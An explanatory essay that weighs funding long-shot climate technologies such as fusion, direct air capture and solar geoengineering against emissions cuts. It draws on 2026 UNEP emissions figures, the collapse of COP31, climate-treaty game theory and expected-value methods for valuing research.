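# Should long-shot climate technologies be funded alongside emissions cuts?

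## The warming outlook and the kinds of long-shot technology

A long-shot climate technology has a low chance of working at useful scale and cost, but would bring a large benefit if it did. Fusion power is the best-known example. Others are machines that filter carbon dioxide out of ordinary air, and proposals to cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. Emissions cuts, also called mitigation, keep greenhouse gases out of the air through measures such as replacing coal plants with wind and solar farms, switching to electric cars and insulating houses better. A ministry or foundation with a climate budget has to decide how much to spend on each.

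Some funders and governments support long-shot climate technologies because they expect countries not to agree on fast emissions cuts. They reason that the world will probably exceed the warming limits its leaders have promised, and that a technology that looks unlikely today could then be extremely valuable. They therefore think it is worth spending a modest sum now for a chance of having it.

Critics answer that the money is a smaller concern than delay. The prospect of a later remedy gives politicians and companies a reason to put off the harder work of cutting emissions now, an effect researchers call mitigation deterrence or, borrowing from insurance, moral hazard. If the remedy then fails, the extra emissions will already be in the atmosphere.

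### The outlook in late 2026

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a yearly Emissions Gap Report, which compares countries' emissions and pledges with what the Paris Agreement's temperature goal requires. The 2015 agreement aims to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The latest report came out on 21 October 2026, and Desdemona Despair (2026), an environmental news blog, reprints its executive summary.

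UNEP estimates that the world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent (GtCO2e) in 2025, give or take 5.5. This unit converts methane, nitrous oxide and other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. (Some older work counts only the carbon in carbon dioxide; one tonne of carbon equals 3.67 tonnes of CO2.) The total is about 0.1 Gt lower than in 2024, well within the margin of error. Fossil CO2 emissions rose, but the rise was offset by a drop of about 0.5 Gt in land-use emissions, which fell partly because 2024 had been an unusually bad year for wildfires. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 Gt, while 124 countries increased theirs by a combined 7.2 Gt.

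UNEP expects about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. Warming would be 2.6°C if governments fully carried out the national plans they file under the Paris Agreement, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) put the two figures at 2.8°C and 2.3–2.5°C, so after another year of diplomacy the projection for current policies had not improved and the one for national plans had worsened.

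In *Limiting Overshoot*, a separate report from September 2026, UNEP also called staying under 1.5°C impossible for the first time, having previously called it unlikely, according to Eos. The World Meteorological Organization sees a 75% chance that average warming for 2026–2030 will already exceed 1.5°C, according to the Climate Centre. Warming could still exceed the target and later come back down, which is called overshoot. UNEP's new benchmark is the lowest overshoot it still considers feasible, with warming peaking at 1.7–1.8°C around the middle of the century and returning to 1.5°C by 2100. UNEP gives the peak a 66% chance and the return about a 50% chance, even if the world does everything on the list.

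The table compares the cuts on that path with those on a less demanding path, which keeps warming below 2°C, and with countries' pledges. All are reductions from 2025 levels. The figures for the two paths are central estimates with wide ranges, such as 30–60% for the 45% cut in 2035.

| Year | Lowest 1.5°C overshoot | Below 2°C | National plans, fully carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 11% | 5–8% |
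| 2035 | 45% | 24% | 11–15% |
| 2040 | 69% | 37% | – |

In 2035 the plans would leave the world 16 GtCO2e a year above the lowest-overshoot path and 6 GtCO2e above the other one. Getting onto the lowest-overshoot path would take cuts averaging 5.7% a year for a decade. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), emissions have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, down from 1.7% a year over the previous quarter-century. The modelled cuts also start in 2025, but emissions barely changed that year, so the world is already falling behind that path. Every further five years of emissions at the current rate adds around 200 billion tonnes of CO2 (GtCO2) to the air and about 0.1°C to peak warming.

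Limiting warming still matters beyond 1.5°C. "Every tenth of a degree we avoid still means less damage," the climate scientist Andrew Weaver told Fortune (2026). UNEP also finds that solar and wind power have exceeded even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015 and that climate policies have measurably lowered emissions, but progress is still too slow.

Governments had a chance to respond a month later at COP31, the 2026 round of the annual UN climate talks, in Antalya, Turkey. The talks ended on 22 November, two days late, without agreement on their main decision. Nearly 200 countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. The Turkish and Australian hosts had proposed an "Antalya pact" that left out fossil fuels, and adding a veiled reference to phasing them out at the last minute was not enough to win agreement. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations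 rejected the pact, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). AFP's report in The New Indian Express, *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026), describes the EU and Saudi Arabia as the main antagonists. The draft did call for more carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide at a power station or factory before it reaches the air, and a Saudi negotiator defended having "all solutions on the table".

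Accounts differ on who was to blame. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, fault the EU for threatening to walk out, and report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak terms on finance. They also report that countries could not agree on the work programme for raising mitigation ambition, which bears more directly on emissions, so they carried it over to the next session. The summit still adopted many smaller decisions. Outside the formal negotiations, around 80 countries signed up to a goal of getting 35% of the world's final energy use from electricity by 2035.

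### Where each remedy acts

People emit greenhouse gases, which build up in the air and trap more heat, raising the temperature. Remedies differ in which of these steps they interrupt, and this determines what they can do for someone planning for overshoot.

Emissions cuts act on the first step. They slow the flow of gas into the air. Much of the carbon dioxide already up there stays for centuries, so a smaller flow still raises the concentration, only less quickly, and the warming from CO2 stops growing only when net emissions reach roughly zero. On UNEP's lowest-overshoot path that happens around 2050, and the temperature peaks at about the same time. Cuts can therefore hold the peak down, but they do little to bring the temperature back afterwards. (Methane is a partial exception, because it breaks down within a decade or so.)

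Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it durably. Removing a tonne has about the same effect on the climate as never emitting it. Unlike cuts alone, removal can exceed what people still emit, which makes the world's emissions "net-negative" and reduces the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. WRI's *Statement* (2026), from the World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington, describes net-negative emissions as part of any return to 1.5°C. UNEP puts the amount at roughly 320 GtCO2 removed and permanently stored over this century. That equals eight years of the world's carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate of about 40 GtCO2 a year, and would lower warming by about 0.16°C under UNEP's rule of 0.1°C for every 200 Gt. UNEP calls the world's ability to remove so much uncertain, so its most hopeful path, usually read as a demand for faster cuts, also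 depends on large-scale removal that may not happen.

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight, most likely with fine particles spread in the upper atmosphere, but it would leave the carbon dioxide in place. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, a law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, and her co-authors describe the consequences in work summarised in the university's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). The oceans would keep acidifying, because carbon dioxide would still be dissolving in them. If the spraying stopped abruptly, warming would rebound sharply, because the greenhouse gases would still be in the atmosphere.

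### Three kinds of long shot

The first kind is new energy sources, chiefly fusion and advanced geothermal power. Like ordinary emissions cuts, these reduce emissions at the source. Fusion plants would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. They would help the climate only by replacing coal or gas plants, so a fusion grant is a bet on cheaper cuts later. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, judges fusion to be close to demonstration after public laboratories passed major experimental milestones in 2025. In *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026), it also warns that the fuel cycle and materials are not ready to scale up, and that gigawatts of fusion power remain some time away. The company Helion aims to run a demonstration plant by 2028, and its rival Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans one for the early 2030s. Even if both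 succeed, fusion can contribute next to nothing to a 45% cut in emissions by 2035.

Advanced geothermal is further along. Conventional geothermal plants need places where hot water already moves through the rock. The newer methods use drilling and engineering to draw heat from rock without that natural flow, which would make geothermal energy usable in far more of the world. Governments paid for nearly all the early work from the 1970s to the 2010s, when private investors stayed away, and large investments are only now beginning to follow. Whether it still counts as a long shot is debatable, since a technology that starts as one can look like a sensible investment forty years later.

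Carbon removal, the second kind, includes both proven methods and long shots. Planting trees and restoring ecosystems are old and proven, although a forest can burn and release its carbon. The long shots are the newer methods, above all direct air capture, in which machines filter carbon dioxide from ordinary air for storage underground. The obstacle to direct air capture is more its cost than the underlying science, and several major first-of-a-kind projects, including some in direct air capture, needed emergency funding or cut jobs in 2025. Carbon capture at power stations belongs with emissions cuts, though press accounts often list it as removal, because it traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the air. It can at best bring a station's emissions close to zero, while direct air capture can remove carbon dioxide that was emitted elsewhere decades ago.

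The third kind, solar geoengineering, is a long shot for a different reason than the others. Few researchers doubt that reflecting sunlight would cool the planet, since large volcanic eruptions have this effect for a year or two at a time, but it is unlikely that anyone could do it safely and with other countries' consent. Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors point to shifts in rainfall that models cannot reliably predict, and UNEP concluded in May 2026 that the method is not currently a viable response to climate change.

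### The scale of the money

In *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026), the IEA expects the world to invest $3.4 trillion in energy in 2026, with about $2.2 trillion going to clean energy (renewables, nuclear power, grids, storage, low-emissions fuels, efficiency and electrification) and $1.2 trillion to oil, gas and coal. The IEA counts research separately. Governments spent $49 billion on energy research and development in 2025, about as much as the world invests in clean energy every eight days. That was down from $53 billion in 2024, and cuts in the United States caused much of the fall. The IEA's February estimate of this spending for 2025 was $55 billion, and that older figure still circulates.

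The two sums don't correspond exactly to spending on emissions cuts and long shots. The $2.2 trillion includes about $550 billion for grids, which carry coal power as well as wind power. The largest share of public energy research budgets in the IEA's member countries, over a quarter, goes to efficiency and other improvements in how people use energy, most of which are not long shots. The $49 billion also consists mostly of grants and leaves out most tax breaks, which make up more than half of public support for business research in the EU and other rich countries. Public spending on energy research in the member countries is around 0.05% of GDP, compared with the 0.1% it reached after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

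Private investors also fund the riskier technologies, but their funding is unsteady. Venture capital for energy start-ups fell for the third year in a row in 2025, to $28.5 billion, as investors turned to artificial intelligence. Fusion still raised $2 billion, nearly $1.3 billion of it in two deals, for Commonwealth Fusion Systems and Helion. Seven areas, including carbon removal, advanced geothermal, fusion, critical minerals and conventional nuclear power, received a third of all energy venture capital in 2025, up from less than 5% in 2015–2019. These figures exclude solar geoengineering because it neither produces nor saves energy.

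## Check whether weak political agreement favours technology

Supporters of long shots often start from failures like the one at COP31. Their argument has four steps:

1. Deep emissions cuts need agreement among countries.
2. Countries rarely agree.
3. Technology can advance without their agreement.
4. Funders should therefore pay for technology too.

The first step rests on free-riding. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost, while the benefit spreads over the whole world. Suppose twenty identical countries each choose a carbon price, a charge on every tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, purely in their own interest. Each will set the price at about a twentieth of the damage that a tonne does worldwide, because the rest of the damage falls on the other nineteen. All twenty would be better off if everyone charged for the full damage, but any one of them would do better still by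 keeping its own price low while the others did so. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

Weak political agreement doesn't block every emissions cut. Solar and wind power have spread quickly as their prices fell, and dozens of countries have lowered their emissions although no treaty could force them to. Countries need agreement mainly for cuts that cost them money, such as making cleaner steel and cement or closing coal plants before they wear out, so the first step of the argument holds for those cuts.

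There is also good evidence for the second step. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for rich countries. Barrett (2022), in *Getting to Zero*, cites an estimate that it cut those countries' own emissions by 7% but did not reduce the world total, once emissions from their imports are counted. The main dispute is over the claim that technology can advance without agreement.

### What two supporters ask for

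In October 2018, Y Combinator, an American firm that invests in very young companies, asked start-ups and non-profit groups for ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air, including ways that were unlikely to work. It described emissions as a collective action problem, one that people can solve only by acting together, and presented the new ideas as a Plan B.

Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, announced the call. In *Frontier Carbon Removal Technologies*, Altman (2018) wrote that the four technologies Y Combinator had chosen "press on the limit of what's possible", and that he did not know which side of the limit they were on. He also wrote that stopping climate change requires both lower emissions and removal, and promised to keep funding renewable energy companies. Y Combinator was therefore seeking long shots alongside emissions cuts. The money was an investor's own, so no government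 had to take it from a budget for emissions cuts.

The Tony Blair Institute, the think tank of the former British prime minister, goes further. Its report *The Climate Paradox* (2025) starts from the same diagnosis: "Political will is receding just as the crisis accelerates." In the foreword, Blair predicts that any strategy built on phasing out fossil fuels in the short term or on limiting consumption will fail. He writes that "we need to alter where we put our focus and resources", and wants carbon capture, by which he also means carbon removal, at the centre. The Institute still calls renewable energy necessary and cost-effective, and domestic emissions cuts vital. But a minister who followed its advice would move attention, and probably money, from emissions cuts to carbon capture and removal.

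The four steps support Y Combinator's request better than the Institute's, because they give a reason to spend something on technology. To justify taking that money from emissions cuts, one would also have to show that a dollar does more good on technology than on cuts, and scarce political agreement does not establish that.

The Institute's own remedies also depend on governments. It wants them to agree to make coal, oil and gas companies store every tonne of carbon dioxide their industries generate, or remove as much from the air. It also wants emissions trading schemes to make companies buy a small share of permanent removals, and it proposes new climate deals among small groups of countries, with China and India at the centre. These remedies need a different kind of agreement, which countries may or may not find easier to reach.

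### Would a treaty on technology be easier?

A treaty on developing technology generally does no better than a treaty on emissions, according to a formal analysis by Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006). The exception is a technology with increasing returns, meaning that each new user makes it cheaper or more useful for the next. Barrett had earlier favoured a technology treaty. In *Towards a Better Climate Treaty*, he proposed that countries jointly pay for basic research and agree on technical standards for using the results. The main attraction was that nobody would have to enforce compliance.

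*Can a Focus on Breakthrough Technologies Improve the Performance of International Environmental Agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw 2009, journal version 2010) gives a simplified version of this reasoning. Each time a country adopts the new technology, every country, including the adopter, gains a benefit of 1. If adopting costs a country 4, no country will adopt alone. A group will adopt together once it is large enough for the shared benefits to cover the costs of adoption and research.

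A treaty lasts only if no member gains by leaving. In the smallest group that breaks even, nobody leaves, because one departure would make the deal unprofitable and it would collapse. In any larger group, a member that leaves saves a cost of 4 and loses a benefit of only 1, since the others carry on without it. So only the smallest group lasts, and its members gain almost nothing. Free-riding continues after the technology is invented, because adopting it is expensive and everyone shares the benefit.

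Hoel and de Zeeuw then change one assumption and let extra research lower the cost of adoption. Once the cost falls to 1, every country adopts in its own interest. In their worked example there are twenty countries, and the adoption cost equals 225 divided by total research spending, so the countries must spend a total of 225, or 11.25 each, to bring it down to 1. Each country then gains 20, pays 1 to adopt and 11.25 for research, and ends up 7.75 ahead. No country cuts its contribution, because the total would fall short and then no country would adopt.

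Countries can fall back on that outcome if a treaty fails, which makes a larger treaty stable. Suppose sixteen countries have signed and one leaves. The remaining fifteen would each get about 7.25 by keeping the treaty and 7.75 by dissolving it, so they dissolve it. The country that left also gets 7.75, less than the 8.5 it would have had by staying.

| Outcome among 20 countries | Countries that adopt | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Average gain |
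|---|---|---|---|---|
| All act as one | 20 | 13.3 | – | 13.3 |
| No treaty, all pay for research | 20 | 7.75 | – | 7.75 |
| Smallest treaty that breaks even | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Largest stable treaty, with the fallback | 16 | 8.5 | 16 | 10 |

This is the best theoretical support for a technology treaty, but it depends on a favourable starting point. The sixteen-country treaty is stable only because all twenty countries would otherwise have paid for the research voluntarily. The same model has another outcome in which no country spends anything, and it doesn't guarantee that countries will reach the better one. The example also assumes that research always succeeds, at a known cost. Hoel and de Zeeuw left uncertainty for later work, although long-shot technologies are uncertain by definition.

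### Technologies that spread once enough countries switch

Barrett's exception, increasing returns, has more practical promise. Ships could run on ammonia made with clean hydrogen, for example, but engines, vessels and ports would all have to change. The first country to switch would pay heavily, while a late switcher would find the ports ready and the engines cheap. Norway, an early mover on electric cars, paid about €1,370 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoided by promoting them, according to an estimate Barrett cites. Past some tipping point, switching is in every remaining country's interest. The prisoners' dilemma then becomes a coordination problem, in which each country wants to do what the others do. A treaty that takes effect only once enough countries have joined can solve that problem without punishing anybody.

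Research can lower the tipping point, which makes it worth more than its direct savings. But the research may itself require cooperation. Barrett works out the case in which it costs more than it is worth to any single country but less than it is worth to all of them together, so no country will pay for it alone. His main historical example is solar panels, whose price fell through the combined efforts of several countries. He cites an estimate that 59% of the fall came from public and private research, 22% from economies of scale and 7% from learning from production.

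Narita and Wagner show in *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies* that increasing returns also make each country less certain of what the others will do. For some technologies, whether the world switches depends entirely on what countries expect of one another. A government that doubts the others will convert their ports has good reason not to convert its own, so a treaty of this kind still requires countries to trust one another.

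Some long shots could gain more from this mechanism than others. Fusion plants might get cheaper as countries build more of them, until they undercut coal. Direct air capture might get cheaper too, but most of the benefit would still go to countries other than the one paying for it. The prisoners' dilemma therefore remains unless the cost falls below what the removal is worth to the country paying.

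### Free-riding on research

The work so far asks whether countries will adopt a technology that already exists. Fusion does not yet exist as a source of power, and somebody has to pay for the attempt. Jaakkola and van der Ploeg (2017), in *Non-Cooperative and Cooperative Climate Policies with Anticipated Breakthrough Technology*, model that stage. Their breakthrough cuts the cost of clean energy by 90% at an unknown date, and countries can bring the date forward by building up a worldwide stock of research. The chance that the breakthrough has arrived by year T is

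1 − exp(−∫H dt), with the integral running from now to year T.

H is the chance of a breakthrough per year, given that none has happened yet, and it rises with the stock of research. Multiplying the chances of failure in each successive moment gives exp(−∫H dt), and subtracting this from 1 gives the formula. If H is constant, the integral is H times the number of years.

At 2% a year for 30 years, the integral of the yearly rate is 0.6. The chance of no breakthrough is exp(−0.6), or 55%, so the chance of a breakthrough is 45%. At 4% a year, the integral is 1.2 and the chance of a breakthrough is 70%. Doubling the yearly rate therefore less than doubles the chance of a breakthrough, raising it by 25 percentage points. Doubling the rate again, to 8%, adds another 21 points.

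The formula makes long shots look too promising because it implies that any technology with a constant positive H will eventually arrive. Some will never work at a useful cost. If there is an even chance that a technology never will, the 45% falls to about 23%.

Jaakkola and van der Ploeg then let each country choose its own research budget and carbon price. Countries free-ride on each other's emissions cuts and on each other's research. In a simulation with just two identical countries, carbon prices start almost 50% below the efficient level, emissions end up 27% above it, and research investment is 76% below it. The breakthrough is expected around 2070, compared with 2027 if the countries cooperate fully.

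Ordinary free-riding accounts for only 19 of the research gap's 76 percentage points. Nearly all the rest arises because each country holds back in the hope that the other will have to spend more later, but both do this and neither gets what it hoped for. In this simulation, the lack of cooperation damages research far more than emissions cuts, which is the opposite of the assumption behind the argument for long shots.

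The gap between the two dates is more informative than the dates themselves, which mean little because nobody has measured how H, the yearly chance of a breakthrough, responds to spending. Jaakkola and van der Ploeg picked a value for that response that would bring the breakthrough in about ten and a half years once research reached its efficient long-run level. At that value, a research stock of $1 trillion gives a 0.42% chance per year. Reaching the efficient yearly chance of about 9.5% would take a stock of roughly $23 trillion, several hundred times what governments spent on energy research in 2025.

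A more serious limitation is that new knowledge in the model reaches every country at once and for free. Jaakkola and van der Ploeg note that firms racing for a patent can instead spend too much, because the winner takes the profits. Some private investors in fusion companies presumably expect such profits. Research can go ahead without a treaty where an inventor can own and sell the result, so the simulation better fits research where that isn't possible.

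### Does a weak carbon price make research more valuable?

A government might accept all this and still reason that, if carbon prices will stay low, more research is needed. Jaakkola and van der Ploeg consider a case where countries fund research jointly but set their carbon prices separately. They think this is more plausible than the reverse, because politicians prefer handing out subsidies to raising taxes. Joint funding always produces more research than no cooperation. Whether joint funding should produce more research than the ideal plan, which also includes full carbon prices, depends on when a breakthrough displaces the most fossil fuel.

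If a breakthrough displaces more fossil fuel when that fuel is cheap, research and carbon prices are substitutes. A carbon price would already have driven out much of the coal and gas that the new technology replaces, so research is worth more without one. Research and carbon prices are complements if a breakthrough displaces more fossil fuel when that fuel is expensive. The new technology then needs a carbon price to attract customers, so research is worth less without one.

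Jaakkola and van der Ploeg think the realistic case is that carbon prices and research are complements. They base this on an estimate that a 1% change in the relative price of clean and fossil energy changes the ratio in which people use them by about 2.5%. If they are right, weak agreement on carbon prices is a reason to spend less on research.

However, the figures in their simulation imply the opposite. The answer also depends on how much more energy people use when energy gets cheaper, and the simulation assumes that a 1% fall in price raises total use by 2%. With both figures in their demand formula, a 90% fall in the cost of clean energy removes only about a quarter of untaxed fossil fuel use. The carbon price then has a smaller market to act on, so cheaper clean energy and the carbon price are substitutes, though only narrowly. A funder therefore cannot work out the right research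 budget from the state of the negotiations.

The long-run carbon levels in the simulation with full cooperation imply that emissions settle at around 13 GtCO2 a year without the breakthrough and around 10 GtCO2 with it. Most of these emissions remain even when clean energy costs a tenth of what it did, partly because people use more energy overall and partly because governments relax the carbon price.

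Barrett (2009), in *The Coming Global Climate–Technology Revolution*, argues that the returns to climate research depend on governments cooperating to raise carbon prices. If they don't, in his view, a cleaner but more expensive technology will have no buyers, and there is little point in inventing it. IEA members' spending on energy research fell after the world adopted its first climate convention in 1992, and picked up only slightly after Kyoto. ITER, the fusion experiment in France, is an exception that countries fund jointly, but Barrett points out that it could bring large benefits unrelated to climate change.

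In *Technology Treaties and Climate Change*, Gersbach and Riekhof propose a treaty that links technology funding to emissions cuts. An international agency would auction some of each country's emissions permits and use the proceeds to top up what inventors earn from licences. Under plausible conditions, this produces more innovation and lower emissions than permit trading alone. But it requires an international permit market, and countries have not agreed on a global one.

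### What each long shot needs from other countries

Whether a technology can advance without political agreement thus depends mainly on who would want to buy it. Fusion and advanced geothermal plants would sell electricity. If their power is cheaper than coal power, utilities will buy it without a treaty, whatever their governments think about the climate. But the price has to fall a long way, and Barrett notes that fossil fuels get cheaper as they lose customers to clean energy, so it would have to fall further still. A modest carbon price would narrow the gap. The research may still attract too little money, but a single funder can correct that without anyone else's agreement.

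Carbon removal has no such customers. Storing a tonne of carbon dioxide underground benefits everyone slightly and nobody in particular, so somebody has to pay for it year after year. In 2009 Barrett cited estimates of $100–200 a tonne for direct air capture and noted that one country or a willing group could technically run the machines without waiting for the rest. In *A Portfolio System of Climate Treaties* (2008), Barrett had judged this unlikely because of the cost. In 2025 the Tony Blair Institute said the cost was still often hundreds of dollars a tonne. At $100 a tonne, the 320 GtCO2 of removal on UNEP's lowest-overshoot path would cost $32 trillion, more than nine years of the world's total energy investment.

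Free-riding therefore makes agreement as scarce for carbon removal as for emissions cuts. A funder can pay for the invention alone, and a lower cost would make it easier for governments to agree later, but the invention does not remove the free-riding that made it look necessary. Estimates of the value of a grant for direct air capture should multiply the chance of technical success by the chance that somebody will pay to use the technology.

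Solar geoengineering has the reverse problem, because it is cheap enough for one country to do alone. Barrett reports an estimate of $25–50 billion a year to offset the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and other estimates are lower. He cites a study projecting that about 3°C of warming would cut India's farming capacity by nearly a third by the 2080s, while raising that of China, Russia and the United States by perhaps 6–8%. In his example, if India cooled the planet to save its harvests, the others might object, intervene by force or try to warm it again.

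Solar geoengineering needs consent, which may be harder to get than money. Barrett still wanted research to begin, so that the world would be prepared for an abrupt change in the climate, but he wanted countries to do it cooperatively and openly. Weak political agreement makes the technology more tempting to keep in reserve but also more dangerous to have, because governments that cannot agree on wording about fossil fuels would have to agree on how warm the world should be.

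## Estimate what a set of long shots is worth

A long shot pays off only if the technology works and somebody wants to use it. Even then, a funder can claim only the part of the success that its money brought about. One formula combines these conditions:

expected value = chance of success × chance the technology is needed × discounted benefit × share of the success owed to the money

The expected value of a bet is the average payoff a funder would get by making it many times. Any single long shot will probably return nothing, so the figure is most useful for comparing bets.

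### One bet

The numbers in this example are invented. A $1 billion programme has a 5% chance of producing a technology that works at useful scale and cost. There is a 40% chance that countries will want the technology and somebody will pay for its use. If both happen, it handles 1 GtCO2 a year for 20 years and saves $50 a tonne compared with the next-cheapest option, for a total saving of $1,000 billion.

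Economists discount later benefits, valuing a dollar less the longer people must wait for it. At 3% a year, a dollar in 35 years is worth about 35.5 cents today. If the savings run from year 25 to year 45, their midpoint is year 35, so the $1,000 billion is worth about $355 billion today. Multiplying by 5% and by 40% gives $7.1 billion, about seven times the cost of the programme.

That figure assumes the technology would have no chance of success without the programme, but other governments and companies may be working on it too. Suppose the chance of success is 5% with the programme and would have been 4% without it. The programme then accounts for one fifth of the expected value, or $1.4 billion. This share can differ greatly from the programme's share of the spending. If a funder pays half the cost of something others would have built anyway, its share of the value is zero.

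Suppose the experts were too hopeful and the chance of success is 1%. If the programme still accounts for a fifth of that chance, its expected value is $0.28 billion, and it loses 72 cents of every dollar on average. The expected value also depends on the discount rate. In 2010, a US government working group used rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5% to estimate the damage done by carbon emissions (Cai 2020, *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*). The table applies all three to the invented programme.

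| Discount rate | Benefit today | 5% chance, full credit | 5% chance, one fifth of the credit | 1% chance, one fifth of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $421bn | $8.4bn | $1.7bn | $0.34bn |
| 3% | $355bn | $7.1bn | $1.4bn | $0.28bn |
| 5% | $181bn | $3.6bn | $0.73bn | $0.15bn |

If the programme gets a fifth of the credit, it breaks even at a 3.5% chance of success with a 3% discount rate, and at a 6.9% chance with a 5% rate. A sensible panel could easily estimate a chance of success above or below those thresholds. The calculation also leaves out any emissions cuts that governments put off because they expect the technology to arrive, which could turn a gain into a loss.

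In 2005 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that the Department of Energy was estimating the benefits of its research as if every programme would meet all its goals, even though it had deliberately set goals that were hard to reach. For research on capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, the committee's panel estimated that meeting every goal on schedule would be worth $120 billion, but that the expected benefit was $35 billion. The panel found benefits only in a scenario where governments limit carbon emissions, and none in the reference scenario or in one with high oil and gas prices.

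A low chance of success did not by itself rule out a programme. The committee's panel on fuel cells for cars thought the department was very unlikely to reach its goals, yet it still expected economic benefits well above the cost. It also found that the department had exaggerated those benefits by comparing fuel-cell cars with a weak competitor. The department assumed that by 2040 fuel-cell cars would go 3.4 times as far as ordinary petrol cars on the same energy, and petrol hybrids only twice as far. The panel expected hybrids to do better. A saving of "$50 a tonne" is open to the same objection, because the next-cheapest alternative will also improve over 35 years.

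Treating success as all or nothing can undervalue a long shot. The panel on efficient lighting expected that a lamp producing 100 lumens per watt would provide about as much benefit as one that met the target of 150. Similarly, a direct air capture programme that aims for $100 a tonne but only reaches $150 may still be worth something in some futures.

The National Research Council's *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase Two)* (2007) applied the method to six programmes. For each one, a panel drew a decision tree, a diagram that branches at every uncertain event, and put a probability on each branch. The panel did this twice, with and without government support, and credited the government's research only with the difference. If industry would eventually have developed the technology on its own, the panel credited the research only for making it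 available sooner.

The results varied widely. Research on hybrid cars would cost $567 million to complete and save $5.9–7.2 billion in the reference scenario, or about $28 billion if oil and gas were expensive. Research on small generators placed close to their users would cost $205 million and save only $46–83 million, depending on the scenario, before counting any environmental or security benefits.

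### The futures that need the technology

The 40% chance of need in the invented example averages over some futures in which the technology is useless and others in which it is extremely valuable. Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015) argue in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* that a funder should look at those futures separately. The social cost of carbon is the total present and future economic damage, in money, from emitting one more tonne. If the average forecast of this cost is too low to justify using a technology, a planner who looks only at the average will conclude that research on it is worthless.

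Cai and colleagues modeled the economy and climate with economic growth that speeds up and slows down at random. In their main case, the social cost of carbon in 2100 averages $78 per tonne of carbon dioxide, with a 10% chance of exceeding $191 and a 1% chance of exceeding $327.

A machine that removes carbon dioxide for $150 a tonne, another invented figure, is not worth running in the average future, where removing a tonne prevents $78 of damage. But each tonne removed yields a net benefit of at least $41 in the worst tenth of futures, and at least $177 in the worst hundredth. Weighting these benefits by their probabilities gives an average of at least $5.50 per tonne. If the machines could remove 1 GtCO2 a year, having them available in 2100 would be worth at least $5.5 billion a year on average, even though they would not be worth running in the average future. This is their option value,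 the value of having a technology available in case it is needed.

The true figure could be lower or higher, depending on why the social cost of carbon is high. In this version of the model, that cost varies with economic growth. A fast-growing economy emits more and has more to lose, but its people are also richer, so a dollar saved matters less to them. That lowers the value of the machines. If the high cost instead comes from a disaster that leaves people poorer, a dollar saved matters more and the machines are worth more. The technology then works like insurance, which is worth buying even when the premiums exceed the average payout.

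Cai and colleagues also model such disasters as tipping points, such as the irreversible melting of the Greenland ice sheet. Once the world has passed a tipping point, lowering the temperature does not reverse it. Carbon removal therefore protects well against a tipping point only if it is running at scale beforehand. A technology that arrives in 35 years may be too late to prevent the disasters that justified funding it.

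A high social cost of carbon also doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay, since governments free-ride on removal as they do on emissions cuts. A funder can therefore split the chance of need into two parts and multiply them. For example, an 80% chance that warming makes the technology worth using and a 50% chance that somebody pays for it give 40%. Weak political agreement raises the first chance and lowers the second, so it can reduce the product.

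A funder can also gain option value by spending in stages. In *Integrating uncertainty into public energy research and development decisions*, Anadón, Baker and Bosetti review studies of how governments should choose energy research. They note that when a funder can revise its decision later, choices that keep options open do better than choices that simply maximise today's expected value. Suppose the invented programme starts with a $100 million pilot that has a 20% chance of going well. The funder spends the other $900 million only if the pilot goes well, and the programme then has a 25% chance of success. The overall chance of success is still 5%, but the expected cost falls from $1 billion to $280 million.

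| Version of the invented programme | Expected gain if the chance is 5% | Expected gain if the chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Spend $1bn at once | $0.42bn | –$0.72bn |
| Pilot first, then decide | $1.14bn | about zero |
| Do nothing | zero | zero |

The 1% column assumes that a good pilot leaves only a 5% chance of final success. All figures use the 3% discount rate and give the programme one fifth of the credit. The gain depends on the pilot being a test that a winning technology would pass and most losers would fail, and on the funder stopping when the pilot fails. If the pilot delays everything by five years, the benefits shrink by about 14%.

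### Asking experts for the odds

There are no cost records for a technology that nobody has built, so funders often have to ask experts. Expert elicitation is a structured way of doing this. An interviewer asks a precise question, such as what electricity from a given kind of plant will cost in 2030 if governments spend a certain amount on research. Each expert answers with a range, which might include a low cost they see only a 5% chance of beating, a middle value, and a high cost they see only a 5% chance of exceeding. The interviewer then repeats the question with a bigger research budget, and the change in the answers is the expert's estimate of the effect of the extra money.

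These answers can provide the chance of success in the formula. If success means a cost below $100 a tonne, and an expert gives that a 5% chance, the chance of success is 5%.

Anadón and colleagues review 31 such studies, most of them carried out between 2007 and 2012. On average, the experts expected higher research spending to cut costs by more than 50% between 2010 and 2030, though this varied greatly by technology. Some also saw a small chance of costs falling by about 10% a year until 2030, or about 88% over 20 years. A planner who used only the experts' middle estimates would overlook that chance.

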